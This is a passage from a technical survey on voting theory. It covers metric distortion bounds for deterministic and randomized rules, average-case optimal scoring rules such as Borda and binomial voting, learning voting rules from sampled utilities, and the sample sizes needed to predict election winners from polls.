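Any set of rankings is consistent with some metric space. Each voter's distances to the alternatives can be chosen between 1 and 3 to match their ranking. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because the direct route from a voter to an alternative is at most 3 units long, while any detour through another alternative and another voter has three legs of at least 1 unit each. The metric assumption does limit how strongly voters can prefer one alternative to another. A voter's distances to x and y can differ by at most d(x, y), and this limit is the same for every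 voter, which is why the metric model needs no unit-sum assumption.

### An even split

Suppose half of n voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a, and let a and b be one unit apart. If a rule elects a, the worst case puts a's supporters at the midpoint, where they are indifferent, and b's supporters exactly at b. The social cost of a is then n/4 + n/2 = 3n/4, three times b's cost of n/4. If the rule elects b, the mirror image gives the same ratio. Therefore, no deterministic rule can have a metric distortion below 3.

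Any lottery must give at least one of the two alternatives a probability p of at least 1/2. In the arrangement where that alternative's total distance is three times the other's, the ratio of expected to minimum total distance is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is at least 2. A fair coin achieves 2 on these ballots, and for some years researchers conjectured that a lottery rule could guarantee 2 on all ballots.

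### Why the loss stops growing

Let o be the best alternative, w the winner, and p the share of voters who prefer w to o. Each of these voters is at least as close to w as to o, so she is at least half of d(w, o) away from o. The social cost of o is therefore at least pn · d(w, o)/2. Electing w instead of o costs the remaining voters at most d(w, o) each. Combining the two gives

$$\text{SC}(w) \le \Big(\frac{2}{p} - 1\Big)\,\text{SC}(o).$$

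The bound does not depend on the number of alternatives, m. Under unit-sum utilities, distortion can be large when the winner's supporters are indifferent, because each then has utility of only 1/m for the winner. When preferences follow distances, a supporter who is indifferent between the winner w and the optimal alternative o is at least half as far from o as w is, and so adds to the social cost of o as well.

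A Condorcet winner has p of at least 1/2 against any o, so its distortion is at most 3. For the hundred voters of the earlier sections, electing a has a distortion of 2/0.51 − 1, or about 2.92. Because 2.92 is a ratio of costs and the earlier 3.88 is a ratio of welfares, the lower figure does not imply a smaller loss.

The best winner can also differ between the two models. In the 99-voter election, c has infinite unit-sum distortion, but two thirds of the voters prefer c to any given rival, so its metric distortion is at most 2/(2/3) − 1 = 2. In *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, Shah (2026) warns that rules designed for one model can do badly in the other, but adds that Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah found rules in 2023 that are close to optimal in both.

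Not every rule has a low distortion bound, even when preferences follow distances. Only 1/m of the voters may prefer the plurality winner to o, and then the formula guarantees a distortion of at most 2m − 1, or 199 for 100 alternatives.

### Deterministic rules: from 5 to 3

Some elections have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Copeland's rule, which goes back to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull, elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head contests. Suppose its winner w loses to o. Then w must beat some x that beats o, since otherwise o would beat both w and everything w beats, and so have more wins than w. Applying the majority bound to w and x, and again to x and o, gives a distortion of at most 3 × 3 = 9. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl improved this bound to 5 with a finer argument, and conjectured that some other rule achieves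 3.

Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang reduced the bound to 2 + √5, about 4.24, in 2019. They kept the two-step comparison but replaced the simple majorities with unequal thresholds. The winner needs only 38.2% support in a direct comparison, which gives a bound of 2/0.382 − 1, or about 4.24.

Weighted-tournament rules use only the share of voters who prefer x to y, for each pair of candidates. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that no deterministic rule with only this information can have a distortion below 3.1828, so achieving 3 requires the full rankings. The paper also gives a weighted-tournament rule that achieves 3.8284.

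Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in 2020 with a rule called Plurality Matching. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a simpler one, Plurality Veto, in 2022. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Each voter in turn then removes one point from her least preferred alternative among those that still have points. There are as many voters as points, so every point is removed, and the alternative that loses the last one wins.

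In the 99-voter election, a, b and d start with 33 points each and c with none. If the voters who rank a first veto first, they remove all of d's points. Those who rank b first then remove all of a's, and the last group has only b left to veto, so b wins. Only a third of the voters prefer b to c, so the majority argument shows only that b's distortion is at most 5. A different argument, set out briefly in *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026), gives a bound of 3.

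Label every point with the voter who contributed it. Each voter v removes exactly one point, and we write v′ for the voter whose point it was, so that every voter is the v′ of exactly one v. The winner w still had points when v made her veto, so v likes w at least as much as the alternative she vetoed, which is the favourite of v′. Call that favourite t. For any alternative o,

$$d(v, w) \le d(v, t) \le d(v, o) + d(o, v') + d(v', t) \le d(v, o) + 2\,d(v', o).$$

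The last step holds because v′ is at least as close to her favourite as to o. When we sum over all voters, each voter appears once as v and once as v′, so SC(w) is at most 3 · SC(o).

A drawback of Plurality Veto is that the order of the voters can change the winner. In the 99-voter election, d wins if the voters who rank b first go first and those who rank d first go next. Kizilkaya and Kempe removed this dependence in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) by having all the voters reduce the scores of their least favourite surviving alternatives simultaneously, at the same rate. The sequential version has the advantage that each voter reports only a favourite and one veto. Chen and colleagues point out that it takes as many rounds as there are voters, and offer a compromise with r rounds and a distortion of at most 2r − 1.

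### Lotteries and the barrier at 3

The simplest lottery, random dictatorship, elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. Its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) includes a short proof using the triangle inequality. If v is the chosen voter and o is the optimal candidate, v's favourite is at distance at most d(v, o) from v and at most d(u, o) + 2d(v, o) from every other voter u. Summing these distances over all voters and averaging over v gives the bound.

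Researchers did not find a rule with distortion well below 3 until 2023, partly because two large families of rules cannot achieve it. One consists of the rules that always elect some voter's favourite. Suppose a star has an alternative o at its centre and 100 arms of length 1, each with a different alternative at its tip and a voter halfway along it. Each voter may rank the tip of her own arm first and o second, in which case these rules elect a tip. The social cost of o is 50 and that of any tip is 0.5 + 99 × 1.5 = 149, a ratio of 2.98. The other family consists of the rules that use only the share of voters who prefer one alternative to another, for each pair of alternatives, even if they choose by lottery.

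That family includes the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. It is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each draw an alternative from a lottery of their choice, and the player whose draw a random voter prefers wins. This means no alternative beats a draw from a maximal lottery with probability above 1/2. Its distortion is 3. In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu showed that a restricted form of random dictatorship does best where the maximal lottery does worst, and that a mixture of the two has a distortion of at most 2.753.

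This record stood for three years, until August 2026, when Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently found the same simpler mixture and proved a bound of 5/2. With probability 1/2, their rule uses a maximal lottery. Otherwise, it runs the simultaneous veto process and elects each alternative with probability proportional to its average score during the process. In the 99-voter election, the maximal lottery always picks c. In the veto process, a, b and d lose points at the same rate, and each wins with probability 1/3. The rule therefore elects c with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

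The two halves of the mixture, a maximal lottery and the veto lottery, complement each other because their bounds are weak in different cases. For any set of alternatives that includes the best one, o, let q be the share of voters who rank some alternative outside the set above o. Let ℓ be the probability that a random voter ranks the lottery's pick below everything in the set. Charikar and his co-authors showed that if ℓ ≤ λq for all such sets, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most the smaller of q and 1/2, which is weak when q is small. For the veto lottery, ℓ is at most q², which is weak when q is close to 1. Either bound alone requires λ = 1, which gives a distortion of at most 3. The average of the two bounds never exceeds 3q/4, so the mixture's distortion is at most 1 + 2 · 3/4 = 5/2.

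Frank describes an election in which the mixture does this badly. Many alternatives are each the favourite of a few voters. A narrow majority of voters rank b second and a third, and the rest rank a second and b third. The maximal lottery elects b and the veto lottery elects one of the favourites. In some space, the average costs of a, b and a favourite are about 1, 2 and 3, so the mixture's cost is about 2.5 times that of a. Ye proved that changing the proportions of the mixture, even separately for each election, cannot improve on 5/2.

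### Stable lotteries again

The next rules drop the mixing and use the stable lotteries that settled the unit-sum case. The committee is k independent draws from one lottery over the alternatives, chosen so that a random voter prefers any given alternative to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The rule elects a single draw from that lottery. With k = 1 it is the maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship.

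Voters who rank o above everything the lottery can pick can increase the distortion most. They may be located exactly at o, so they add nothing to o's cost but add their full distance from the winner to the lottery's. Under a maximal lottery, half the voters can rank o this way. Suppose they are all at o, every alternative in the lottery is 2 units from o, and the other half rank o last but are 1 unit from everything. The average cost is 1/2 for o and 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/2 for the lottery, a ratio of 3.

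With k = 2, o can beat both draws with a probability of at most 1/3. In the worst case, a quarter of the voters stand at o, and each of the others ranks o above a third of the lottery. Then o beats both draws with probability 1/4 + 3/4 · (1/3)² = 1/3, exactly the limit. The other voters are 1 unit from o and from the alternatives they like better, and 3 units from those they like less. The average cost of o is 3/4, and that of the lottery is

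$$\frac14 \cdot 2 + \frac34\Big(\frac23 \cdot 1 + \frac13 \cdot 3\Big) = \frac74,$$

so the ratio is 7/3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, prove that nothing worse can happen. A larger k limits the voters at o more tightly but allows more voters to rank o fairly high. The best whole numbers are 2 and 3, both of which give 7/3, and k = 4 gives about 2.38.

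The proof uses the fact that if one draws k + 1 alternatives from such a lottery and a random voter keeps her favourite, the result has the same distribution as a single draw. This holds because an alternative with probability D is the favourite with probability at most (k + 1) · D · 1/(k + 1) = D, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal. For an individual voter, however, the favourite of k + 1 draws is usually much better than a single draw, especially for voters close to o, whose losses are hardest to bound. The proof subtracts a measure of this improvement from each voter's loss. The required inequality then holds for each voter, and the subtracted terms average to zero across voters.

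Shah draws k at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of fixing it, which gives a distortion of 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues report that he has since lowered this to about 2.136. If a voter ranks an alternative above a share r of the lottery, the alternative beats k draws with probability $r^k$. Cai and colleagues allow any increasing function of r in place of $r^k$. Their best function rises steeply near r = 1, to restrain the voters located at o, and gives a distortion of at most 2.1248.

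That theorem gives the best published bound, although papers from autumn 2026 give different figures for it. Ghasemi et al. and Chen et al. give 2.137, the result in the first version of the paper by Cai et al. Lin and Wang give 2.1248, from the current version. A computer-checked proof released with that version tightens the bound to 2.12466 and shows that no function can bring it below 2.12465. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the main ideas of the original proof, and its successor GPT-6 Astra found the tight value for this family.

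Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved a lower bound of 2.11264 for all lotteries, refuting the conjecture that 2 is achievable. A gap of about 0.012 remains. Closing it will take a different kind of rule or an election that gives a higher lower bound. Cai and colleagues doubt that any natural rule would exactly match a bound that comes from such an artificial election.

These lotteries may give some chance to many alternatives, which makes them hard to explain to voters. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a uniform draw from a published list of fixed length can achieve distortion below 3. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (Jianhao Jia and Bo Peng, 2026) proves that a long enough list brings the distortion arbitrarily close to 5/2, and that the length needed does not depend on the size of the election. *Beating Metric Distortion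 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reduces the list to two alternatives with unequal probabilities. Its general improvement on 3 is too small to matter in practice, but if half the voters share a favourite, a lottery over two alternatives guarantees distortion of at most 7/3.

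## The best rule when the distribution of utilities is known

The guarantees so far hold even for the worst utilities that fit the ballots. If the distribution of utilities is known, we can instead look for the rule that does best on average. Boutilier and colleagues show that this is a scoring rule when the distribution treats all alternatives alike, and they give its scores.

### Why it is a scoring rule

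In their average-case model, each voter's utility function is drawn independently from the same known distribution D. A voter's utilities need not sum to 1. D must be neutral, meaning that relabeling the alternatives leaves it unchanged. Voters break ties between equally liked alternatives at random. A rule is average-case optimal if, on every preference profile, it elects an alternative with the highest expected social welfare given that profile.

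The optimal score for position k is the expected utility of a voter's k-th choice:

$$s^*_k = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x) \mid x \text{ is ranked } k\text{-th}\right].$$

To see why, suppose a voter ranks x third. Because D doesn't depend on the alternatives' names, her expected utility for x is the expected value of her third-highest utility. The other ballots don't change this expectation, because the voters' utilities are independent. Summing these expectations over all voters gives the expected welfare of x, which equals its total score.

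Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Rosa Ferrer proved their version of the theorem this way in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (2011), working independently of Boutilier and his co-authors. They assumed that a voter's utilities for different alternatives are independent. The 2015 version by Boutilier and his co-authors needs only neutrality, so it also covers unit-sum utilities, which are not independent because they must add up to 1. For example, if all unit-sum utility functions over four alternatives are equally likely, the optimal scores are 25/48, 13/48, 7/48 and 3/48.

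Boutilier and colleagues took a longer route, through a theorem that H. Peyton Young published in 1975. Young considered rules that may return several tied winners and that ignore who cast which ballot. He proved that such a rule is a scoring rule if and only if it has three properties:

- It is neutral: renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way.
- It is consistent: if two separate electorates have some winners in common, the combined electorate elects exactly those common winners.
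- It is continuous: if one electorate elects only a, then enough copies of that electorate will outvote any other group of voters added to it.

The rule that maximizes expected welfare is neutral because D is neutral. It is also consistent and continuous, because an alternative's expected welfare in a combined electorate is the sum of its expected welfares in the two parts. For consistency, if a is best in both parts and b is not best in at least one, then a has higher total expected welfare than b. For continuity, suppose a leads every rival by at least ε > 0 in one electorate. Then t copies of that electorate give a a lead of at least tε, which for large t exceeds any advantage a rival has among the added voters.

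Lotteries, which help greatly in the worst case, don't help here, because the expected welfare of a lottery is a weighted average of the expected welfares of the alternatives and so can't exceed the highest of them. The choice of zero for the utility scale affects distortion but not the winner here, because adding a constant to every utility raises every alternative's score equally.

### Borda and its neighbours

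Suppose each utility is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. A voter's m utilities cut this interval into m + 1 gaps, and all the gaps have the same expected length. (Place m + 1 random points on a circle, and cut the circle at one of them. The arcs between neighbouring points are interchangeable, and they become the gaps.) The lengths add up to 1, so each gap has an expected length of 1/(m + 1). Below the k-th highest utility lie m + 1 − k gaps, hence

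$$s^*_k = \frac{m+1-k}{m+1}.$$

With four alternatives, the scores are 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Multiplying them by 5 and subtracting 1 gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are the Borda scores. Neither step changes the winner, so Borda is optimal among all voting rules for this distribution.

For the hundred voters of the first section, with three alternatives, the scores are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected welfare is 62.75 for a and 62.25 for b. Electing a can lose almost three quarters of the available welfare in the worst case, but under this distribution a is the slightly better choice.

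Robert Weber's earlier *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978) evaluated voting systems using a measure of "effectiveness". It found Borda markedly better than plurality with three or more candidates, and essentially as good as any system with many candidates. Boutilier and colleagues describe this result as asymptotic optimality among scoring rules, under a different measure from their own.

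For other distributions, Apesteguia and colleagues show that the best scores depend on where on the ballot the utilities are far apart. If high utilities are more common than low ones (an increasing density), a voter's utilities for her top choices tend to be close together and those for her bottom choices further apart. The best rule then puts larger gaps between the scores for the bottom places and leans towards negative voting, where each voter names only the alternative she likes least. If low utilities are more common, it leans towards plurality.

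The table gives the optimal scores for four alternatives, rescaled to run from 1 to 0.

| Distribution of each utility | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, density 2 − 2x (mostly low) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 (Borda) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1, density 2x (mostly high) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 with equal probability | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
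| 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the 99-voter election, where everyone ranks c second, c wins whenever the score for second place is above the average of the four scores, as it is under the first four distributions. Under the last one, a voter seldom likes more than one alternative, so a second-place ranking adds little expected welfare, and c's total is about 5.2, against 11.5 for each of its rivals. So we can't tell from the rankings alone whether c is a good compromise.

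The result also depends on measuring welfare as the sum of utilities. If the aim is instead to make the worst-off voter as well off as possible, the optimal rule need not be a scoring rule. Apesteguia and colleagues approximate it with a scoring rule that is closer to negative voting. For uniform utilities and four alternatives, its scores are 1, 0.89, 0.67 and 0.

### Expected distortion

Expected welfare doesn't show how close a rule comes to the best alternative, so Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) returned to a ratio in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*. For a given preference profile, they draw random utilities consistent with it, divide the welfare of the rule's choice by that of the best alternative, and average over the draws. Their ratio is the inverse of the usual one, so expected distortion lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The usual ratio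 can have an infinite average even when all utilities lie between 0 and 1, because the winner's welfare is occasionally almost zero.

Gonczarowski and colleagues treat the utilities as random but still assume the worst possible ballots. They justify this with the example of a policy maker who fears bad press. The ballots become public after the count, and a newspaper could work out that the winner probably provides far less welfare than another candidate would have. The actual utilities never become public, so she doesn't need a guarantee for the worst possible utilities.

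With two alternatives, majority rule maximizes both expected welfare and expected distortion, whatever the distribution. With five or more, the two aims can conflict. In one construction, a voter has a tiny chance of an enormous utility. This possibility dominates the expected welfare, so the welfare-maximizing rule elects the alternative with the most first places. But in nearly every draw no one has such a utility, and an alternative that everyone ranks second is far better, so the rule's expected distortion is worse than the best possible by a factor of order m.

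The construction needs a distribution that changes with the numbers of voters and alternatives. If the distribution stays fixed as the number of voters grows, total welfare gets close to its expected value, and the welfare-maximizing rule comes arbitrarily close to the best expected distortion. Gonczarowski and colleagues could therefore focus on expected welfare.

### Binomial voting

The optimal scores require the whole distribution, which a real election organizer is unlikely to have. Binomial voting, the rule that Gonczarowski and colleagues propose, uses fixed scores instead. The k-th place on a ballot earns

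$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{m}\binom{m}{\ell}$$

points, which for four alternatives means 15, 11, 5 and 1.

These numbers count outcomes of four coin tosses. Each utility has at least an even chance of reaching the distribution's median, ν. If a fair coin toss decides this for each of four alternatives, a voter's k-th choice reaches the median when at least k coins land heads. Of the 16 outcomes, 15 have at least one head, 11 at least two, 5 at least three and 1 has four. Binomial voting is therefore the optimal rule for the fair-coin row of the table.

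If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, binomial voting achieves at least a ν/2 fraction of the highest possible expected welfare on every preference profile. This holds because a voter's expected utility for her k-th choice is at least ν times its score divided by $2^m$. The average score on a ballot is $2^m/2$, and the winner's average score per voter is at least this high. The winner's expected welfare is therefore at least nν/2, while no alternative's expected welfare can exceed n.

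For uniform utilities, this guarantees only a quarter of the optimum, and a rule that ignores the ballots can match it. An alternative picked uniformly at random has an expected welfare of n times the mean utility, and the mean is at least ν/2 because at least half of the probability lies at or above ν. The theorem's contribution is a deterministic rule with this guarantee. The rule can do much better than its bound. With uniform utilities, it elects c in the 99-voter election, with an expected welfare of 59.4, compared with 49.5 for a random pick.

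A voting rule must depend on the distribution of utilities to do well in general. Suppose there are 10,000 alternatives, every voter ranks x 500th, and the others share the remaining places evenly. If each utility is 1 with probability 6% and 0 otherwise, a voter likes about 600 alternatives, so nearly everyone likes x, and any other choice achieves about 6% of its welfare. If the probability is 4%, a voter likes about 400, so almost no one likes x. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that sees only the ballots can do well in both. Gonczarowski and colleagues use this idea to prove that no single rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for all distributions.

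Borda is optimal for uniform utilities. If a continuous distribution assigns every event a probability within ε of its probability under the uniform distribution, with ε at most 10%, Borda loses at most a fraction 5ε of the optimal expected welfare. With n voters and m alternatives, plurality achieves at least 1/m of the optimal expected welfare, or 1/n if there are fewer voters than alternatives. This holds for every distribution, even when the median is zero and binomial voting's bound guarantees nothing. The reason is that at least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, and no alternative can have higher expected welfare than one that every voter ranks first. Gonczarowski and colleagues conjecture that no rule can improve on this guarantee without some condition on the distribution.

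Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 voting rules on elections simulated from survey data, spatial models and standard random models. Most rules produced very similar total utility, but plurality was among the few that did badly.

Partial knowledge of the distribution also helps. If the organizer knows the three quartiles, a generalized version of binomial voting guarantees a quarter of their sum, which is 0.375 for uniform utilities, up from 0.25. As the number of known quantiles grows, the scores approach the optimal ones.

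### Every ranking equally likely

If the distribution is neutral and voters are independent, each voter is equally likely to submit any ranking, whatever the others submit. Social choice theorists call this model impartial culture. Under it, the choice of winner matters little in large elections. With 10,000 voters, four alternatives and utilities uniform on [0, 1], each alternative has a welfare of about 5,000, and the best typically beats the average by only about 30, or 0.6%. Any rule does well on average, so a guarantee for each preference profile is more useful than one that holds only on average.

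*Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) shows that rankings can nevertheless fail on average. The paper averages over the ballots as well as the utilities, and divides the expected welfare of the best alternative by that of the rule's choice. In its example, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise 0, so on average only one utility is 1. The voter who has it ranks that alternative first, but the other voters' rankings are random, so her ballot looks like theirs. The best alternative has an expected welfare of at least 0.63, but with enough voters no rule can achieve more than 4/m, so choosing at random is close to optimal.

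But when utilities are 0 or 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs keep the ratio at most 27, however many voters and alternatives there are, by asking each voter one question. They ask for her utility for the alternative at a single position on her ballot, chosen so that about as many alternatives lie above it as she is expected to like. If her answer is 1, she must also like every alternative she ranks higher. They count only the approvals that the answers imply and elect the alternative with the most.

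Boutilier and colleagues call impartial culture unrealistic, and the hundred-voter election shows why. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance that all hundred voters would put c last would be one in 3^100, or about one in 5 × 10^47. Anyone who saw those ballots would conclude that c is a weak alternative. But under the model with uniform utilities, each voter's expected utility for c is still 1/4, the same as if she alone had ranked it last.

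Gonczarowski and colleagues name the same assumption as the main limitation of their own work. They note that in practice some alternatives are stronger than others, and that an American voter whose favourite is a Republican will probably prefer a second Republican to a Democrat. They add that such assumptions are common and often lead to insights that generalize.

The theorem itself is more fragile because it needs the expected welfare to be a sum of separate contributions from each ballot. This fails when one voter's ballot is evidence about another voter's utilities, and the best rule then may not be a scoring rule. Scoring rules are still simple enough to be worth optimizing, and Boutilier and colleagues use sampled utility profiles, which can come from any distribution, to choose the scores.

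## Choosing a voting rule from sampled utilities

The formula for the best scores requires that voters' utilities be independent, that their distribution treat all alternatives alike, and that someone know that distribution. Boutilier and colleagues drop all three requirements in their last model, which they expect to have the greatest practical impact. Instead of using the formula, one collects the utilities behind a number of elections and chooses the voting rule that would have produced the most welfare in them.

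The model assumes a distribution D over whole utility profiles. One draw from D is a complete election, with every voter's utility for every alternative, so voters may resemble one another and some alternatives may be stronger than others. The designer need not know D. She sees t independent draws, $\vec u^1, \dots, \vec u^t$, with the preference profiles $\vec\sigma^1, \dots, \vec\sigma^t$ that they produce. From a class F of voting rules she picks the one with the highest total welfare on the sample:

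$$\hat f \in \arg\max_{f \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sw}(f(\vec\sigma^i), \vec u^i)\right].$$

This is the sample-optimal rule. The expectation is only over random tie-breaking. Once she has chosen the rule, voters only need to submit rankings. Boutilier and colleagues note that the same method works for other measures of welfare, such as the utility of the worst-off voter.

Suppose ten friends have voted on a film and on a restaurant, with three options (a, b and c) each time, and someone has recorded their utilities.

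- For the film, two friends rank a, b, c and value a and b at 1/2 each. Three rank a, c, b and are indifferent. Four rank b, c, a and care only about b. One ranks c, b, a and values c and b at 1/2 each.
- For the restaurant, six rank a, c, b and four rank b, c, a. Everyone values their top two options at 1/2 each.

Let F contain the scoring rules with scores 1, s and 0, where s lies between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0, Borda has s = 1/2 and 2-approval has s = 1. In the film vote, a gets 5 points, b gets 4 + 3s and c gets 1 + 7s. In the restaurant vote, a gets 6, b gets 4 and c gets 10s. The winners depend on s as follows.

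| Score for second place | Film winner (welfare) | Restaurant winner (welfare) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 1/3 | a (2) | a (3) | 2.5 |
| s between 1/3 and 0.6 | b (6.5) | a (3) | 4.75 |
| s between 0.6 and 0.75 | b (6.5) | c (5) | 5.75 |
| s above 0.75 | c (1.5) | c (5) | 3.25 |

Any s between 0.6 and 0.75 is sample-optimal.

### What the guarantee covers

With enough samples, the sample-optimal rule is probably almost as good as the best rule in the class. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. If t is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

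$$\mathbb{E}_{\vec u \sim D}\left[\text{sw}(\hat f(\vec\sigma), \vec u)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{f \in F}\, \mathbb{E}_{\vec u \sim D}\left[\text{sw}(f(\vec\sigma), \vec u)\right] - \varepsilon.$$

Both sides are averages over D. Boutilier and colleagues' definition is stricter. It requires the inequality to hold "for any utility profile", which their theorem does not prove. Suppose that 999 votes in 1,000 look like the film vote and one looks like the restaurant vote. A sample of 100 votes contains no restaurant vote about 90% of the time. Borda then ties for the best rule on the sample, and the designer may well choose it. In a restaurant vote, Borda elects a, with welfare 3, where the best rule would have achieved 5. That loss is large, but it averages only 0.002 per vote, and the theorem limits only the average. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden,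 2015) applies the same method to choosing among algorithms and defines the error as a difference of averages.

The guarantee doesn't bound distortion either. In the restaurant vote, the sample-optimal rule elects c, which nobody ranks first, so the rule's worst-case distortion is infinite. Electing c is still the right decision if the recorded utilities are typical.

The learned rule is also compared only with the best rule in F. Suppose one option on every ballot is to stay at home, and the friends who favour it always feel strongly about it. A scoring rule treats all alternatives alike, so it can't give their ballots extra weight, however many samples there are. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call the loss due to the limits of the class the approximation error, and the loss due to limited data the estimation error. A larger class reduces the approximation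 error and tends to increase the estimation error.

The set of all voting rules is too large to choose from using samples. Ten voters can rank three alternatives in about 60 million ways, and a rule could do perfectly on the sampled rankings while electing any alternative on the rest. Boutilier and colleagues add that an arbitrary rule might be impossible to communicate except by listing every preference profile. As a compromise, *Learning to Elect* (2021) trains neural networks to maximize average welfare, using a design that ignores the order of the voters and can handle numbers of voters absent from the training data.

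Welfare must also lie in a bounded range, a condition that the theorems of Boutilier and colleagues leave out. Suppose 2-approval beats plurality by 100 million units of welfare in one election in a million, and plurality is ahead by one unit in all the others. On average, 2-approval is better by about 99 units. But a sample of 1,000 elections misses the exceptional one 99.9% of the time, which makes plurality look better. For any sample size, the same problem arises if the exception is rare and large enough. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for payment contracts in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*. A class with unlimited payments is no more complex, by the standard measure, than one with limited payments, but no finite number of samples is enough to learn a good contract from it.

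Unit-sum utilities bound an alternative's welfare between 0 and n. Dividing by n gives welfare per voter, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the easiest scale for interpreting ε. An ε of 0.05 means the chosen rule loses at most 0.05 in welfare per voter on average. To get the same ε in total welfare, the designer would need n² times as many samples.

### Sample sizes for k-approval

Choosing k for k-approval is the simplest case, because there are only m − 1 rules to compare. The argument for any finite class takes two steps.

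First, fix one rule. Its average welfare per voter on the sample is the mean of t independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this mean is more than ε/2 away from the rule's true average is at most $2e^{-t\varepsilon^2/2}$. The probability that it happens to at least one rule in F is then at most |F| times as large, which is no more than δ when

$$t \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|F|}{\delta}.$$

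Second, suppose that every rule's sample average is within ε/2 of its true average. The sample-optimal rule's sample average is at least as good as that of the truly best rule. Sampling error can make the sample-optimal rule look better than it is by at most ε/2, and the best rule look worse than it is by at most ε/2, so the sample-optimal rule's true average is at most ε worse than the best rule's.

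With ten alternatives and ε and δ both 0.05, the formula requires about 4,700 sampled elections. With 100 alternatives it requires about 6,600, so the number of alternatives has little effect on the sample size. The error has a much larger effect, because halving ε quadruples the sample.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that data from thousands of elections with known utilities may be hard to get. They suggest asking people to choose between gambles, which reveals utilities, or fitting a statistical model to choices people have already made. The designer can draw as many samples as she likes from a fitted model, but the guarantee then applies to the model's distribution, which may differ from the true one. Sampling is useful even when D is known exactly, because it offers a way to compute a good rule when no formula exists.

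### Polls and other uses of "sample"

In two other lines of work on voting, samples are other kinds of data. Ariel Procaccia and co-authors had earlier studied how to reconstruct a scoring rule from examples that contain no utilities, only a preference profile and the winner the rule elects for it. In polling, a sample is a single ballot, and the aim is to predict the winner of one election under a known rule.

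Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, an extended version of a 2015 paper, analyse the obvious polling method, which draws ballots at random, runs the voting rule on them and announces the winner. They assume nothing about how the votes are distributed except that the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner, is at least εn, where n is the number of ballots. Without such a condition, one unsampled ballot could decide the election.

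In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. A margin of εn means that the winner leads every rival by at least εn approvals, so it is enough to estimate each candidate's share of approvals to within ε/2. The argument used for k-approval, applied to m candidates instead of m − 1 rules, gives

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

ballots. For ten candidates, a 5% margin and 95% confidence, that is about 4,800 ballots, whether the electorate is a town or a continent. Choosing k takes about the same number of samples, but each one is an entire election.

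The table gives the order of the number of ballots for several rules. The lower bounds that involve m or k hold for a fixed δ.

| Voting rule | Enough ballots | No method can do with fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| k-approval | log(k/δ)/ε² | log(k)/ε² |
| Borda, approval voting | log(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Plurality with a runoff | log(1/δ)/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |
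| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |

For plurality, which is k-approval with k = 1, the required poll size does not depend on the number of candidates. The candidates' shares of first-place votes add up to 1, so only a few can have shares large enough to be badly misjudged. The paper's introduction extends this result to every k that is small relative to the number of candidates. That can't be right, since the paper's own lower bound grows with log k. The large bound for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, may well be far from tight.

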